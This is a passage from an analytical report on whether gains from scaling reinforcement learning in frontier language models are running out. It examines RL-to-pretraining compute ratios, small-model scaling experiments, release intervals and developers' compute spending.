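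Others give more weight to models or methods. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index and suggested that part of the rise was a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new, larger family of models. With that jump included, the later trend was about 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, and gives RL as an example.

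Outsiders can't tell from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) whether returns from RL are falling. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that finding is about AI research as a whole, so returns from RL in particular could still be falling.

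Most of these measures are also limited to tasks with checkable answers, where RL works best. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November update included some open-ended work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

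Internal company figures point to a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to estimate that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and everyday work differs from METR's self-contained tasks. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

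Such a gap could come from falling RL returns, or from RL that still works well on checkable tasks but has never transferred far beyond them. Repeated tests on open-ended work, with the base model and token budget held fixed, would help distinguish the two. The gain from each tenfold increase would shrink over time if returns were falling, but would have been small from the start if RL had never transferred well.

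## The ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute

Benchmark scores reflect everything a developer does, so they are weak evidence about RL alone. The amount of compute a developer uses for RL is a more direct guide to budget saturation, because further tenfold increases add little to total training compute only while RL is a small part of it.

People report RL compute relative to pretraining compute as either a ratio or a share. The ratio is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, and the share is RL compute divided by the sum of both. A ratio of 25% corresponds to a share of 20%, and a ratio of 100% to a share of 50%.

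### Figures for individual models

Until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Figures for the ratio since then vary greatly.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2%, all post-training | Disclosed processor-hours |
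| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 20%, later about 5.5% | Outside estimate, then disclosed costs |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% | Disclosed processor-hours, converted by outsiders |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% | Outside estimate with a guessed answer length |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | Launch chart |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10% to 200% | Range assumed by Epoch AI |
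| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10%, all post-training | DeepSeek's statement |

The best-known estimate of this ratio, 20% for DeepSeek-R1, was probably too high. Epoch AI reached it by comparing an estimate of R1's RL compute with the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's later cost figure for the whole R1 project amounts to 147,000 processor-hours, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) implies about 2.66 million for pretraining. These figures put the ratio at about 5.5%, even with R1's imitation training included.

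Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra shows how much the ratio depends on the base model. Its RL stage took 140,000 processor-hours, nearly the same as the R1 project on similar chips, and its benchmark scores were comparable. But Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining used about 13 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's. By Epoch AI's figures, Ultra's ratio is about 0.4%, less than a tenth of R1's.

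Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has a far lower ratio still. Its RL stage had 90 steps, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens. By the common rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this stage used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 14 billion parameters. However, Phi-4-reasoning had first learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia's model had learned from examples written by R1. A low ratio can therefore mean that a model got much of its reasoning ability from another model's RL.

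Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is too wide to show how much room OpenAI had left to scale RL. A tenfold increase in RL compute would raise total training compute 1.8 times if the ratio were 10%, and sevenfold if it were 200%.

DeepSeek comes closest to providing a series of ratios over time. Its ratio rose from 0.2% for V3 to about 5.5% for R1 and over 10% for V3.2, although the V3 and V3.2 figures cover all post-training, not just RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) names low post-training compute as one reason open models lagged behind closed ones. If its ratio was not far above 10%, DeepSeek could still have increased RL compute tenfold at the end of 2025 without doubling its total training compute.

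Josh You's forecast for Epoch AI implied that the ratio at the frontier would level off around the middle of 2026. Few developers besides Cursor have published figures from 2026 that could test this. Others describe scale in different units. The pseudonymous blogger codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 51 million sandboxes (isolated software environments) for RL on its Kimi K3 model. That is clearly a large programme, but we can't calculate a ratio without knowing the compute used per sandbox.

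### What counts as RL compute

Even a disclosed ratio can be hard to interpret, because developers can draw the boundaries of RL and pretraining in different places. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, proposed splitting RL compute into three parts:

RL compute = generating rollouts + updating the model + grading

Wilhelm and Kao trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with roughly fixed compute budgets and varied the share used for updates. In a model with 3 billion parameters, runs with simple rule-based graders earned the highest training reward when updates used about 72% of the compute. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share was about 44%. The grading model used part of the budget, leaving less for everything else, so they warn against taking the lower share as a sign that the model needed less learning.

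Their results are more useful for deciding how to count compute than for choosing the best recipe. On 500 questions from two standard mathematics tests, the best setting for each type of grader scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, so updates took less compute than in ordinary RL. They recommend that developers publish total compute together with the compute for each part, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

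Xiaomi's cost breakdown for MiMo-V2.6-Pro comes close to this. Counting only updates would put the cost of its RL at $1.1 million instead of $2.6 million. Grading was the smallest part of the cost, but it may grow as developers extend RL to work that a simple program can't check, because they then need models as graders. This could increase RL compute even if the model got no more practice.

The ratio also depends on the unit. Processor time varies with how well each stage uses the hardware, which is why *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts FLOP instead. If RL performs a quarter as many FLOP per processor-hour as pretraining, a developer that spends equal processor time on both has a ratio of 100% in hours but 25% in FLOP. Counting only the model's own FLOP leaves out the computation done by the machines that run environments.

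**RL on other models.** A developer can also do RL on one model and transfer the results to another. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then used distillation, in which the final model made its own attempts and learned to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialists. This replaced the final RL stage that had combined skills from all subjects in the previous version. Counting only RL on the final model would leave out the specialists' training and could suggest that DeepSeek had abandoned RL.

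Some researchers count mid-training as part of pretraining, while others group it with RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that gave RL 20%, 50% or 80% of a budget shared only with mid-training, so these percentages are not shares of all training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a method that can mix mid-training data into RL updates, which blurs the boundary between the two stages.

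Models now write many of the tasks and environments used in RL, and the compute for this usually falls outside the training run. That compute may matter a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm. A developer could therefore improve RL by using more compute to make tasks while its reported RL compute stayed the same.

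Published ratios usually cover only the final training run, leaving out experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If experiments and failed runs make up a larger share of RL compute than of pretraining compute, these ratios understate RL's share of total compute.

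**Reused base models.** Developers often build several releases on one round of pretraining, so the ratio depends on whether it counts the original pretraining or only what was added later. DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing the pretraining of an existing model on about 946 billion tokens, around 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had used for V3. If every token took the same compute, post-training that used 10% as much compute as the original pretraining would use about 1.6 times as much as the continued pretraining. Continued pretraining can also be very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports about 15 trillion additional tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

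There are so many ways to calculate this ratio that a twofold difference between two developers means very little. Comparisons between one developer's releases are more reliable, provided that the developer counts the same things each time and hasn't moved its RL to teacher models.

### The best split in small chess models

The best ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute may change as budgets grow, so a change in the ratio developers use may not be a useful warning that scaling is running out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives the most direct experimental evidence on this. The researchers used chess because they could check every move exactly and even tiny models can learn to play, which made it practical to train models with many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute.

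They followed the usual stages of language-model training. First, they pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. They then trained the models to imitate written-out reasoning, consisting of possible continuations of a game followed by the best one. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if it found every move in the solution. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

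The results fitted a law that connects the two stages:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C ÷ Cref)

- L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in unseen games.
- f(L) is the score the model reaches with a reference amount of RL compute, Cref.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.
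- C is the RL compute actually used.

Models with a lower pretraining loss score higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Another round of pretraining could therefore make further RL more productive, as Beren Millidge expects.

The researchers combined this law with an established law for pretraining to predict the best split for budgets they hadn't tested. For each of 13 model sizes and 260 budgets, they compared 400 ways of dividing the compute. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million, which correspond to RL-to-pretraining ratios of 25% and 39%. Extra pretraining helped less once a model was good, so the best split gave more of the budget to RL.

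It is risky to apply these percentages to frontier models. The law has no ceiling because the researchers derived it from the early part of the sigmoid, as most of their runs were too short to show where the curve levels off. It therefore can't show how a developer should divide a budget when RL is close to saturation. The largest budget in the calculation was also only 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

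The best RL share also depends on what the developer wants to improve. In the chess models, RL steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly in all but the smallest. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than RL did. A developer that samples many answers and can pick out the right one might want a lower RL share than one whose users see a single answer.

The researchers checked part of the law outside chess with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They started RL from 14 points in its pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. More pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement during RL. They didn't calculate the best split for mathematics, so the rise from 20% to 28% has been shown only for chess.

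### A model in which the best share falls

Theory doesn't guarantee that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning keeps rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. In its version of pretraining, a one-layer network learns which features of the data carry useful information. A learner then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions.

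The learner can improve through imitation training, which corrects each decision separately but uses some wrong labels, or through RL, which rewards it only if every decision in a series is right. In a series of six, a learner that guesses at random earns a reward 1.6% of the time, while one that is right on 90% of individual decisions earns it 53% of the time. RL therefore starts slowly, and starting with some imitation training gets the learner past that stage.

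Patel and colleagues calculated the best division of compute among pretraining, imitation training and RL. Pretraining always received the largest share. RL's best share rose at first as the total budget grew, then fell. Longer imitation training speeds up the start of RL and raises the accuracy RL eventually reaches, so for a fixed amount of pretraining, the best split shifted towards imitation as the post-training budget grew. Less accurate labels shifted it back towards RL.

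Even when RL's best share of compute fell, training with all three stages beat training without RL wherever compute was the main limit. The chess result probably differs partly because the chess researchers used a fixed recipe for imitation training. Their calculation compared only pretraining and RL, so the split could not shift towards imitation as the budget grew.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that one-layer networks leave out most of what makes real models work, and that they didn't count the cost of obtaining labels. Their percentages are no guide to how OpenAI or DeepSeek should divide compute. But together with the chess experiments, their model shows that the best RL share can rise or fall while RL is still useful.

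### Why the share can mislead

A simplified version of the problem shows what moves the best share. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points to a score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *b* points. The best split is the one where a little more compute would add the same amount in either stage:

a ÷ pretraining compute = b ÷ RL compute

Rearranging this gives:

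best RL share = b ÷ (a + b)

If pretraining adds 30 points per tenfold increase in compute and RL adds 10, the best RL share is 25%. Ord suggests that a balanced developer might use three times as much compute for pretraining as for RL, which gives the same share. If returns from RL halve to 5 points, the best share falls to 14%. But it also falls to 14% if returns from RL stay the same and returns from pretraining double to 60 points. Outsiders who saw only the share could not tell which had happened. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so better pretraining is a serious alternative explanation for a falling RL share.

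Developers also lose little by missing the best share. With the original numbers, putting 10% of the budget into RL instead of 25% loses 1.6 points, and putting in 50% loses 2.3, while a tenfold increase in the whole budget adds 40. A developer might therefore choose a different share because a new data centre suits pretraining, or because a release date leaves no time for more RL.

The share can fall sharply while RL is growing fast. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on pretraining and one on RL. For its next model, it increases pretraining tenfold and RL fivefold:

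| | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second model | 10 | 5 | 33% |

The second model used five times as much RL compute as the first, which is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the extra RL adds about 7 points. Reporting only that RL's share of compute fell from a half to a third would wrongly suggest that RL had been scaled back.

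Something similar could have happened at DeepSeek. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, took about three times as much compute as pretraining V3, according to the 6-FLOP rule. V4-Pro used 33 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, and has 49 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) instead of 37 billion. If DeepSeek had only doubled its post-training compute, the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute would have dropped from 10% to about 7%.

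Conversely, a rising RL share can hide poor returns. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining compute at 10 units and starts with 1 unit of RL compute, or 9% of the total. It wants RL to add 10 points to its next model's score.

- If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, RL compute must rise to 10 units, and the share reaches 50%.
- If each tenfold increase adds only 5 points, RL compute must rise to 100 units, and the share reaches 91%.

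A developer determined to hit its target would thus devote a larger share of its compute to RL when RL was working less well. Competition might push it to do this for a while, particularly if it had no better way to improve the model.

The share can also rise without any more RL. Epoch AI gives a rough example in which a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, the developer could reach similar performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which would raise the post-training share from 1% to 9%.

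### When flat RL compute would be a warning

The absolute amount of RL compute is more informative than its share. If a developer stops increasing RL compute even though its total training budget is still growing and it has enough suitable tasks, it has probably concluded that more RL isn't worth the money.

Ordinary rebalancing could not easily keep RL compute flat while the total budget grows. In the simplified model, RL starts with 25% of the budget. If the total budget grows tenfold and RL compute stays the same, RL's share falls to 2.5%. For that to be the best split, returns from RL would have to fall 13-fold relative to returns from pretraining. If returns from pretraining doubled instead, the best split would still increase RL compute almost sixfold. Flat RL compute would therefore give fewer false alarms than a falling RL share as a sign that RL scaling is running out.

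The condition about tasks distinguishes curve saturation from task saturation. A developer might hold RL compute flat only because it has run out of problems at the right difficulty. The evidence for curve saturation would be stronger if the developer had plenty of tasks that its model solved only sometimes, but chose not to train on them for longer.

Three other explanations for flat RL compute would need checking. More efficient generation or a better training recipe could let a developer do more RL with the same compute, so it would help to know the number of rollouts. RL can also move to other models, as it did with DeepSeek's specialists, and the total should include the compute used to train them. And a developer may skip one increase in RL compute for practical reasons. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time, experimental compute or post-training data to scale RL further for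 GPT-5, which probably used less total compute than GPT-4.5. Flat RL compute in two or more successive models would be much harder to explain this way.

This sign could appear early inside a company, because a developer that saw its scaling curves flatten could change its next training budget months before releasing the resulting model. Outsiders would learn of the change no earlier than the release, and perhaps much later, as they did with DeepSeek-R1's costs. Published figures could still be used to predict slower progress in later models, but only if developers disclosed RL compute in absolute terms, the total training budget, and some measure of how many useful tasks remained. Developers have not published all three for any model in the table.

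## Release timing and spending on other ways to improve models

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for RL, but their release dates and some of their spending are public. If the gains from scaling RL were nearly exhausted, a developer would have less to release or would spend its money on other ways to improve models. Ordinary business decisions also produce both changes.

### Intervals between releases

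The table counts calendar months between the main releases of three developers. It leaves out most small models and most updates to Anthropic's Opus line.

| Release | Months since the last | Base model, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| o1 (December 2024) | | GPT-4o, by one account |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2 | New and larger |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 | GPT-4o, by one account |
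| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 3 | |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 1 | |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3 | |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 1 | |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 3 | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | Possibly new; OpenAI won't say |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 2 | |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | | Probably shared with Sonnet 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3 | |
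| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 5 | |
| **Google** | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 3 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 8 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 8 | New |

OpenAI's average interval between major releases was 2.7 months up to GPT-5 and 2.1 months after it. This small change depends on which releases count as major. Without GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, the earlier average is four months and OpenAI's pace seems to have doubled. Some recent releases came very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the newsletter Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, seven weeks later.

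The intervals between Anthropic's releases look long only because the table omits most Opus models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and five more Opus models by the end of October 2026 (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5), or about one every two months.

A long gap between releases can wrongly suggest that a lab's methods have stalled, as Google's gap could have in August. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google went more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class. Argon then scored 53 on the firm's index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had also kept improving its smaller models during the gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points below Argon and 11 points above the older, larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

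After the gap, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. The table counts only the first, because the four were not successive improvements.

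### Why dates say little about RL

Frequent releases are to be expected whether RL is working well or is near saturation. Pretraining a new base model takes months, but another round of RL on an existing one can be cheap, as Xiaomi's $2.6 million run was, so a developer whose RL is working well can ship each improved version as soon as it is ready. Near saturation, a developer that can no longer make large improvements would ship small ones quickly to keep customers interested.

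The interval only shows how a developer divides up its progress:

gain per release = gain per year × months between releases ÷ 12

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, releases four months apart would gain 4.7 points each, and releases two months apart would gain 2.3 points each. The gain per release can therefore halve because releases come twice as often, even if progress hasn't slowed. Only a fall in the gain per year would suggest saturation, and it would appear after progress had already slowed.

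Even the gain per release can be hard to measure, because the test can change between releases. Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports a score of 59 for Carbon four weeks later. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 over the same period, probably because Artificial Analysis had updated its index, so most of Carbon's apparent six-point gain may come from that update.

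Competition also affects release dates. In July 2026 Google said it would release new models and updates almost monthly. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes this plan as a response to rapid releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed and that Google released interim models to fill the gap. Google had therefore decided to speed up before anyone outside the company could know how well Gemini 4's RL would go.

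Safety reviews also delay releases. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but only security experts and selected partners had access until Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. Google also offered Carbon first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and said it would collect feedback and adjust its safeguards before a wider release. Thirteen days is about a fifth of a two-month interval, so measured intervals between models can change noticeably depending on whether they use announcement or general release dates.

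Governments may also influence the timing. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Google restricted Argon two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement (גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, "Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public"). The timing doesn't prove that the agreement caused the restriction. A review of fixed length would delay every model equally and leave the intervals between releases unchanged. Introducing a review or making it longer would lengthen the intervals for reasons unrelated to RL.

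A gap between large model releases would have to last longer than eight months to be unusual, because Google has twice gone that long and then released a much better model. A longer gap would still deserve attention, but by then benchmark scores would probably show the slowdown too.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Spending could give an earlier signal than release dates, because a developer pays for a training run before releasing the model. GPT-5 is the clearest case so far. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

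Epoch AI attributes this to unusually good returns on post-training. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less.

This explains how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI says post-training needs many experiments, which take more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI had little of either to spare. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller base model.

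OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

If spending moves out of RL, people could wrongly conclude that RL scaling is finished, just as many did about pretraining when money moved from it to RL. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines declaring that scaling was dead, a view that GPT-4.5's disappointing reception and GPT-5's smaller run both seemed to support. Yet in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before.

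Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought post-training could not keep growing faster than the total budget for much more than a year, after which total training compute would return to its earlier trend. This argument does not depend on the returns from RL falling. The prediction could fail if good pretraining data or RL environments ran short. It could also become hard to check, because developers may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether that compute should count.

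### The return to larger pretraining runs

OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6's training compute, but a rough comparison is possible. GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites, and the newer H100 is about three times as good. Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 processors. If those were no better than H100s and ran for as long as GPT-4's, the run used about 12 times as much compute:

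(100,000 × 3) ÷ 25,000 = 12

Ord says GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, so Epoch AI's prediction probably came true, particularly if OpenAI used processors newer than the H100. But a shorter run would change that conclusion, and Brockman spoke of a training run, which could include RL.

Google's return to pretraining is clearer. Aragon Research reported that Google was pretraining a new base model, Gemini 4, in July 2026. It gave no compute figure, so the report doesn't show how large the run was.

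Transformer gives two reasons why the largest pretraining runs had paused, and neither is that such runs had stopped working. One was a shortage of processors. Continuing the old trend with GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size needs at least 200,000 processors for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for everything, including serving its users. He thought that committing so many to one run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

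That constraint has eased a great deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. A run on 200,000 processors would have used 40% of OpenAI's supply at the start of that year and about 12% at the end. OpenAI could have returned to large pretraining runs simply because it had enough compute. You still didn't expect a 10²⁷ FLOP run before 2027.

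The other reason was that reasoning methods offered cheaper gains. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". In his view, developers return to pretraining when RL is no longer unusually good value for money. If so, renewed pretraining would mark the end of cheap gains from RL, which Ord and Amodei both expected, but each further tenfold increase in RL compute would still improve models.

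### Most research compute is not in the final run

Even a precise figure for a final training run would leave out most research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of released models with each company's total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
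| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from documents published for their stock market listings. Denain and Wu matched them to models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for compute some months before a release. They then estimated the cost of each final run:

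cost = FLOP ÷ (processor's peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved) × price per hour

The share of peak and the price are assumptions, so the error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a family of video models. Excluding their final runs lowers the central estimate to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. The broad finding still holds, because final runs were a minority at all three companies.

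The remaining 77–90% pays for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, and models the company never releases. Some of this is RL, but outsiders can't tell how much. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on research compute, with 5 on RL in the final run and 30 on RL experiments. The next year it spends 3 on RL in the final run and 50 on RL experiments. Spending on RL for the released model has fallen by 40%, while total RL spending has risen by about half.

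Anthropic reported much larger totals in its public filing in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion. If both figures measure the same thing, spending rose by about two-thirds from the first quarter to the second. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, slightly more than twice that quarter's compute spending.

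These totals show that Anthropic could afford more RL, which supports Amodei's argument about who will pay for scaling. But it's impossible to tell from them whether Anthropic spent more on RL, because it could move money between pretraining, RL and serving customers without changing the total.

Anthropic's long-term commitments are no more specific. Forlini reports $542–567 billion for future compute and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. The difference is close to the sum of two items that Forlini describes separately, $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of data-centre rent. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, so Anthropic has reserved capacity without yet knowing how best to use it. Commitments that long reflect confidence in demand for AI, and would make sense whether or not RL had much room left to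 scale.

### Google's explanation of Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Argon nevertheless scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index. According to Decrypt's coverage in October 2026, Google attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress and its faster releases. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build their successors. Faisal lists the work involved: designing model architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging.

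The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up parts of the work without yet speeding up research as a whole. Consistent with this, The News International reports that code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more Gemini 4 launches.

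Neither explanation shows how much RL contributed. More compute could mean a larger pretraining run, more RL or both. Using AI to generate training data could include writing RL tasks, so part of what Kavukcuoglu calls self-improvement could be a better supply of those tasks.

Alphabet's budget is also inconclusive. Aragon Research reports that the company raised its 2026 capital spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, but this pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers, search and advertising. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's AI compute, for both training models and running them for users.

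### When pretraining and RL are complements

A shift in spending from RL to pretraining doesn't necessarily mean that RL scaling is running out, because better pretraining can make RL more effective. In the chess experiments, models pretrained on more data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The two stages do sometimes compete, and GPT-5 seems to have been such a case, since OpenAI used post-training in place of a larger pretraining run.

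A hypothetical example shows how this can change a budget. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points, and a developer has already made two such increases. It can afford either a third increase or, for about the same money, a better base model that adds 7 points directly and raises the gain from each RL increase to 12 points.

| Choice | Direct gain | Extra gain from repeating the same RL | Total |
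|---|---|---|---|
| A third tenfold increase in RL | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A better base model | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The developer should choose the new base model, even though RL on the old one works as well as ever. The new model is the better choice only because of the 4 extra points from RL. After the switch, the next tenfold increase in RL compute adds 12 points instead of 10, so the developer has more reason to pay for it than before.

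Meta appears to be investing in both computing capacity and RL. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that the company is building five computing clusters of at least one gigawatt each, and that about 3,000 of its engineers make RL tasks and environments full-time. Meta would be unlikely to assign so many engineers to this work if it thought RL was nearly exhausted.

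New clusters can also make a developer look more committed to pretraining than it is. Kan and colleagues explain that signals take at least half a millisecond to reach a site 100 kilometres away, so processors that must stay closely synchronised work best in one region. Pretraining usually needs this synchronisation, whereas developers can spread RL across the world quite easily. A developer may therefore use its largest new site, which outsiders would notice first, for pretraining and run a growing amount of RL on scattered older sites.

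Renewed pretraining by itself should hardly change anyone's estimate of how close RL is to saturation, because it is about as likely if RL has reached a ceiling on the current base model as if RL has plenty of room left. A developer that had reached that ceiling would also want a better base model, as Millidge says companies already do. A developer that starts training from scratch, as Cursor has done, could have either motive.

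The developer's use of RL after it has the new base model is more informative. If pretraining and RL are complements, RL compute should rise again on the new base, and spending on RL experiments should hold steady or grow. If RL is nearly exhausted, RL compute would stay flat on the larger base even as the total budget grew.

Total budgets are growing so fast that a cut in the dollars spent on RL would be easy to notice. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a budget triples, RL spending falls in dollars only if its share drops to less than a third of what it was, for example from 30% to under 10%.

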